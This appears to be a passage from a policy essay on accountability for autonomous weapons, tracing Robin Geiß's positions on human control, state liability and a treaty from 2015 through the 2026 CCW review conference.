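In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board, 66 of them children. According to Crootof, the ship's Aegis combat system had mislabelled the plane as a fighter, and the crew authorised the attack despite data suggesting that it was no threat. The United States eventually agreed to pay 61.8 million dollars but never admitted fault, and the Navy never publicly punished anyone. People made the final decision, so keeping a human in charge does not guarantee that anyone will be held personally accountable. The payment also seems unlikely to have given the families everything they were owed.

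In *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Sparrow (2007) argues that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, and that relatives are entitled to know who that is and what their reasons were. He imagines an intelligent weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it calculates that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. In his view, blaming the programmers would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. Blaming the commander would be unfair, because the commander did not control the choice. Punishing the machine would be pointless unless it could suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unethical.

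The convoy differs from Sparrow's example, which he designed to rule out targeting error. He accepts that if a weapon is merely unpredictable, the comparison with long-range artillery may be close enough. A gunner's commander knows that some shells will land in the wrong place and remains responsible for the decision to fire. By that reasoning, the commander who launched the munition could bear moral responsibility for the thirty deaths, even though a court would have no grounds to convict. Sparrow's responsibility gap arises only with weapons that choose their own ends in some stronger sense.

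Sparrow considers only the programmer, the commander and the machine, and never asks whether a state could answer instead. A state could do so in part, because reparation for a breach can include an acknowledgement and a formal apology as well as money, and the state could tell the families why the software failed and who approved the launch. State liability does not carry the condemnation of a criminal conviction, however. That matters little in the convoy case, where nobody deserves conviction, but it would be serious if states began paying for reckless attacks to avoid trials. State liability therefore has to supplement criminal law, as Crootof intends.

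### Would states accept it?

Crootof thinks states might accept liability for unintended harm. The United States has compensated some foreign civilians under domestic law since 1918, and NATO members have agreed on ways for civilians to claim damages for wrongs by visiting forces. She thinks states object less to paying than to being called criminals, so a separate category for unintended harm could appeal to them. She also predicts that the public will demand prosecutions after a disaster even if no one is guilty, which gives governments a reason to prefer liability.

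The evidence for this is thin. A state that pays voluntarily decides how much to pay and whether to admit anything, and strict liability would take away that choice. The payments have also been small. She cites a figure of about 32 million dollars in American payments to civilians in Afghanistan and Iraq from 2001 to early 2007, roughly half of what the airliner cost. Payments on that scale would hardly make a large army reconsider a launch. States have also negotiated more than a dozen treaties on liability for environmental damage, but few have entered into force.

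Someone would also have to decide the claims. In 2016 only 72 states accepted the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, and China, France, Russia and the United States were not among them. Crootof suggests a special tribunal with independent representatives who could sue on behalf of victims. But the states with the most autonomous weapons would pay the most, and any one of them can block a decision in the CCW. Strict liability therefore looks unlikely in the near future, and the other part of Geiß's proposal, specified duties of care, is more realistic.

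States are most likely to accept liability if they can pay without admitting that they did anything wrong, but Sparrow thinks an admission is much of what relatives are owed.

Both Crootof and Geiß wanted rules in place before the first disaster. An article in Ethik und Militär quotes Geiß's 2015 warning that international law might again arrive "one war too late".

### Could liability make these weapons look acceptable?

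Strict liability usually applies to activities that are dangerous but lawful, such as keeping a tiger or blasting rock. Crootof acknowledges this, and considers autonomous weapons too useful to criminalise and a ban unlikely and "possibly even detrimental". Geiß, by contrast, had called for a binding ban on completely autonomous lethal weapons only six months before his Geneva statement.

The two positions are compatible, because a state can owe compensation for harm done with a forbidden weapon, and liability would still be needed for autonomous weapons that a ban did not cover. But Geiß did not make this connection in Geneva. He described deployment as a high-risk activity and discussed how to manage the risk, without limiting his liability proposals to weapons under human control. A government that opposed a ban could have quoted most of his statement to argue for compensation instead.

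That would leave out his dignity argument, which applies even when the weapon makes no mistakes. In all of these schemes, a state pays for failing to take care or for harming people it should have spared, such as the families in the convoy. If an autonomous weapon attacked enemy soldiers without supervision and never hit anyone else, the state that deployed it would owe nothing, even though Geiß had asked states to ban this kind of weapon.

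## What has he said about control and new law as UNIDIR director?

As director of UNIDIR, Geiß has talked mostly about military artificial intelligence (AI) in general, with autonomous weapons as one part of it. In an interview for Genève internationale's *The Interview*, from about September 2021, he did not mention autonomous weapons. He called himself a kind of "chief innovator" there and said that the institute's "informed, impartial analyses" could advance disarmament.

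In October 2023 he told the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, that UNIDIR was investing significantly in work on AI, according to the official record, *First Committee 24th meeting* (United Nations, 2023). He did not say how much human control weapons need, who should answer for unlawful harm, whether IHL is enough, or whether states should adopt a treaty. His silence on these questions is weak evidence of a change of mind, because he had ten minutes to describe the whole institute's work and spent part of that time on its finances.

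### What kind of human control?

His most substantial text from these years is *Introduction to Research Handbook on Warfare and Artificial Intelligence* (Geiß and Lahmann, 2024), written with Henning Lahmann, his co-editor on the handbook and his co-author in 2018. They write that the overarching challenge is to ensure that AI extends people's ability to decide "without hampering or replacing it". In 2015 Geiß had required a human decision only where important interests such as life or physical integrity were at stake. The 2024 statement covers military decisions generally, even the choice of a supply route, but it describes an aim rather than a legal duty.

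The introduction distinguishes four degrees of control. Under direct control, a person steers the system constantly. Under shared control, the system does some tasks by itself; for example, a drone might fly alone but wait for a person before attacking. Under supervisory control, it can do everything by itself while an operator watches and can take over. A fully autonomous system works with no person involved.

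Supervisory control is the difficult case for weapons. Geiß and Lahmann note that it is common where communication delays rule out shared control, such as under the sea or in space. A delay does little harm when a machine is mapping the seabed, but when it is choosing targets, the delay that prevents a person from approving an attack may also prevent that person from cancelling it. They do not say whether such supervision would satisfy Geiß's earlier demand that a human make the final decision.

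Geiß and Lahmann also rank systems by how critical they are to people's rights and society's values. Software that selects targets is far more critical than software that predicts when equipment needs maintenance, and systems for detention or surveillance fall in between. Treating criticality as a matter of degree helps with awkward cases, such as an interceptor that might mistake an airliner for a missile. In 2015 Geiß wanted a human to make every critical decision, but in 2024 he and Lahmann asked for more careful scrutiny of the more critical systems before and during deployment. A machine that selects human targets could in principle pass that scrutiny, even though the 2015 rule would have excluded it.

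That difference may mean little, because the editors were introducing a book by many contributors and said they did not want to pre-empt them. They had also published these ideas in a 2021 article, so some of the thinking may date from before Geiß joined the UN.

His later remarks on control are brief. In February 2026 he spoke at a REAIM summit on responsible military AI in A Coruña, Spain. UNIDIR (2026) quotes him as saying that military AI, with proper governance, "could help reduce harm to civilians", because it can give commanders a clearer picture of the battlefield, show them what is uncertain and help them use force more carefully. This resembles Arkin's case for autonomous weapons, but an army could get all these benefits from software that only advises a person. For example, if the software shows that a "tank" may be an excavator, an officer can look again before firing.

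On 30 June 2026 Geiß gave a lecture at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The university's centre for security and strategy (CISS), which helped to organise the lecture, reports in *Dr. Robin Geiss Delivers Lecture at Tsinghua Global Vision Lecture* (2026) that he wanted states to build international law and human control into the entire life cycle of AI systems. If he meant control at every stage, including the moment of attack, his demand is about as strict as it was in 2015. If control at some stages is enough, an army could argue that its engineers and reviewers controlled a loitering munition while they built and tested it, even though nobody controls it when it dives. The centre's summary is too short to show which he meant.

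### Accountability and existing law

In 2016 Geiß argued that a state that deploys an autonomous weapon should be responsible for the harm the weapon causes. In the handbook introduction, he and Lahmann only ask how to ensure that accountability "can always be established" when AI systems break international law and cause damage, and which due diligence duties follow from customary law.

The editors leave the answers to their contributors. Antonio Coco and Talita Dias regard due diligence as a prudent way to complete the rules on responsibility. Binxin Zhang argues that gaps in the present rules need specific new regulations, and that lawyers should not stretch existing law with implausible interpretations. Both positions overlap with what Geiß said in 2016, but the editors state that the chapters do not necessarily reflect their own views.

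Geiß returned to accountability in May 2025, at a seminar in Tokyo hosted by the Japan Institute of International Affairs. The institute's summary, *Emerging Technology in International Peace and Security* (2025), describes his scenario in which drones and satellites collect battlefield data and send it to data centres, where AI systems analyse it and decide what to attack. No human takes part, which Geiß said raises the issue of human agency and accountability.

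This is harder than the case of a single munition that strikes the wrong convoy, because the mistake might lie in a satellite image, in the analysis or in the drone's software, and a different company may have supplied each. Geiß's 2016 argument would still help the victims attribute the network's conduct to the state, since the whole network belongs to an army, but it would not help them prove what went wrong. According to the summary, he raised the problem in Tokyo but did not repeat his proposals on liability.

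Geiß has mostly addressed whether IHL applies, rather than whether it is sufficient. He and Lahmann wrote that military decisions made with the help of AI must conform to IHL at all times. Russia, the United States and the states that want a treaty could all agree with that. In Tokyo he identified a gap in international law concerning the risks that new technologies pose to civilian infrastructure such as electricity grids and public transport. He did not say there whether IHL is sufficient for autonomous weapons.

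### Does he still want a treaty?

Geiß and Lahmann wrote in 2024 that fear of falling behind other militaries is rational, but that it must not come at the expense of "legal guidelines that bind all involved actors at the international plane". They were concerned that arms control talks had stalled. They supported binding rules but did not specify what the rules should forbid. They described one camp that wants an outright ban on machines making lethal targeting decisions and another that prefers more permissive regulation, but did not join either. In 2015 Geiß had been much closer to supporting a ban.

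At a seminar in Tokyo, Geiß came closest to endorsing a treaty. He said that drones had become default weapons within a decade and that, although people still control most of them remotely, armies are under growing pressure to make them more autonomous. He described the UN Secretary-General's proposal for a treaty by 2026 that would prohibit certain practices, "especially life-and-death decisions made by algorithms". The host's summary of his talk describes the timeline as "ambitious but justified" by the pace of technology. Calling the deadline justified implies that the treaty is worth having, but the wording is the host's and does not commit Geiß to every part of the proposal.

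The same summary calls the two-tier approach a compromise between a complete ban and unregulated development. The remark comes from the general discussion, in which two ambassadors also took part, and the institute does not identify the speaker.

A year later, in Beijing, Geiß sounded more pessimistic. Yang reports in *‘Machine warfare is coming’* that he considered a global convention on military AI unrealistic in the current political climate. He noted that countries broadly agreed that IHL must apply to AI weapons, that humans must keep control over the use of force, and that AI must stay out of nuclear command and control. This is consistent with what he said in Tokyo, because a convention on all military uses of AI would be much broader than a treaty on autonomous weapons, and he could want a treaty while doubting that states will agree to one.

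He also suggested a moratorium on crossing critical technical thresholds, which scientists would define. He said he wished the United States and China would take up the issue. Two governments can agree more easily than 128, and a pause is easier to accept than a permanent ban. But the moratorium's effect would depend on the thresholds, which he did not specify in the remarks Yang reports. If they concerned only the most advanced AI, the moratorium would not affect a munition that matches heat signatures with a stored profile of a tank, because that technology already exists. His 2015 ban, by contrast, depended on whether a machine makes the decision, however simple the machine is.

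### The 2015 proposal and the two-tier approach

In 2015, Geiß recommended a binding ban on completely autonomous lethal weapons and a requirement of the highest possible human control over critical decisions. This resembles the two-tier approach, which also combines prohibitions with rules for the remaining weapons. The main difference is that Geiß based the prohibition on whether a human makes the decision, while the two-tier proposals mostly base it on a weapon's effects, its targets or its ability to comply with IHL.

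The table applies his proposal and two versions of the two-tier approach to weapons from earlier examples. It assumes that each weapon works predictably.

| Weapon | Geiß, 2015 | ICRC, June 2026 | Expert group's draft, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles without approval | Allowed if it puts nobody's life at risk | Allowed within limits | Allowed within limits |
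| Munition that selects a tank by itself | Prohibited if it counts as completely autonomous | Allowed within limits | Allowed within limits |
| Robot that shoots people without approval | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited only if it cannot comply with IHL |

Geiß would prohibit the most in these cases, because a tank has a crew, which makes attacking it a critical decision. The expert group's draft would prohibit the least, though it also recommends restricting autonomous weapons to military objects.

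Unlike Geiß's ban, the two-tier proposals would prohibit a weapon that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians even if a person approved every shot, provided that it still counted as autonomous. Existing law would also prohibit it. Geiß's control requirement, however, is stricter than the draft's because it depends on what is technically feasible and not on the context.

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, proposed another version in 2023, which Geiß and Lahmann quote without endorsing. It would prohibit weapons that function "without human control or oversight, and which cannot be used in compliance" with IHL, and regulate all others. The scope is unclear because of the word "and". If a weapon must meet both conditions, one that kills without human control but can be used in compliance with IHL would not be banned. If either condition is enough, the proposal comes close to what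 Geiß wanted in 2015, though merely watching a screen could still count as "oversight".

Guterres and the ICRC used clearer language in their joint appeal the same year. According to UN Geneva's *Autonomous weapon controls* (2026), they said that humans must keep control over life-and-death decisions and that states should prohibit machines able to take lives without human involvement. They asked for a binding instrument by 2026. Geiß had asked for much the same in his 2015 study, but their appeal does not show what he thought in 2023.

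Global Issues' *‘Politically unacceptable, morally repugnant’* (2025) reported that states had reached a consensus on a two-tier approach by May 2025. They had not settled what counts as an autonomous weapon or how to write "meaningful human control" into law. Those questions largely determine how many weapons a treaty would prohibit.

### An institute that serves every state

Geiß's post may partly explain why he has not campaigned for the 2015 ban in these speeches. UNIDIR is an autonomous institute within the UN that advises all member states, including those opposed to a treaty. In 2023 he told the First Committee that the institute could perform a "critical bridge-building function". A director who publicly took one side on autonomous weapons might find it harder to bring both sides together.

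Funding could also matter. In the same speech Geiß said that voluntary contributions made up more than 90 per cent of UNIDIR's funding and that the regular UN budget paid for only two of its 66 positions. By then 34 donors had given or promised money for 2023, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, two of which, Russia and the United States, oppose a binding instrument. Contributions not tied to particular projects were also falling, which gave donors more say over what the institute worked on.

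UNIDIR (2026) reports that during his week in Beijing as the institute's director, he gave the lecture, met a vice minister of the Communist Party's international department, and promoted its new AI centre as a way to help governments build expertise. UNIDIR calls itself a "trusted partner" of member states.

None of this shows that the post changed what he says. The handbook carries a disclaimer that its authors' views are not necessarily those of the UN or UNIDIR, so he could have repeated his call for a ban there. In Tokyo he called the treaty deadline justified, although some of UNIDIR's donors opposed the treaty. He may also have changed his mind, or decided that AI which helps commanders choose targets is now the more urgent problem.

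His staff's work isn't evidence of his opinion either, because a director can approve it without holding any particular view on a ban. Lopez Conte (2026), *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy*, describes a collection of scenarios that UNIDIR published in July 2026. The scenarios explore possible uses of autonomous weapons and the difficulties of complying with IHL, which is useful both to governments that want a treaty and to those that prefer to rely on existing law. UNIDIR and the UN human rights office have also written voluntary guidelines for companies.

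### The talks in 2026

In March, states in the expert group were discussing whether to agree on a non-binding text that might lead to later negotiations on prohibitions and regulations, Le Poidevin reported.

On 25 August, a week before the group's last session, Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric renewed their appeal. They warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" by letting machines target people autonomously, according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). They wanted negotiations on a binding instrument to begin at once. Swissinfo reported that, at a press conference that month, the UN and the ICRC could not confirm whether anyone had ever used such weapons.

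The group agreed on a set of elements in September, leaving the next step to the review conference that the parties to the CCW hold every five years. When the conference opened on 16 November, Guterres urged delegates from more than 120 states to move towards negotiating a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", as Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots'* (2026) reported.

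The conference gave the experts until 2028 to work out the instrument itself, not just its elements, again by consensus. It did not open treaty negotiations or decide whether the instrument would be legally binding. States will therefore miss the 2026 deadline that Geiß had called justified.
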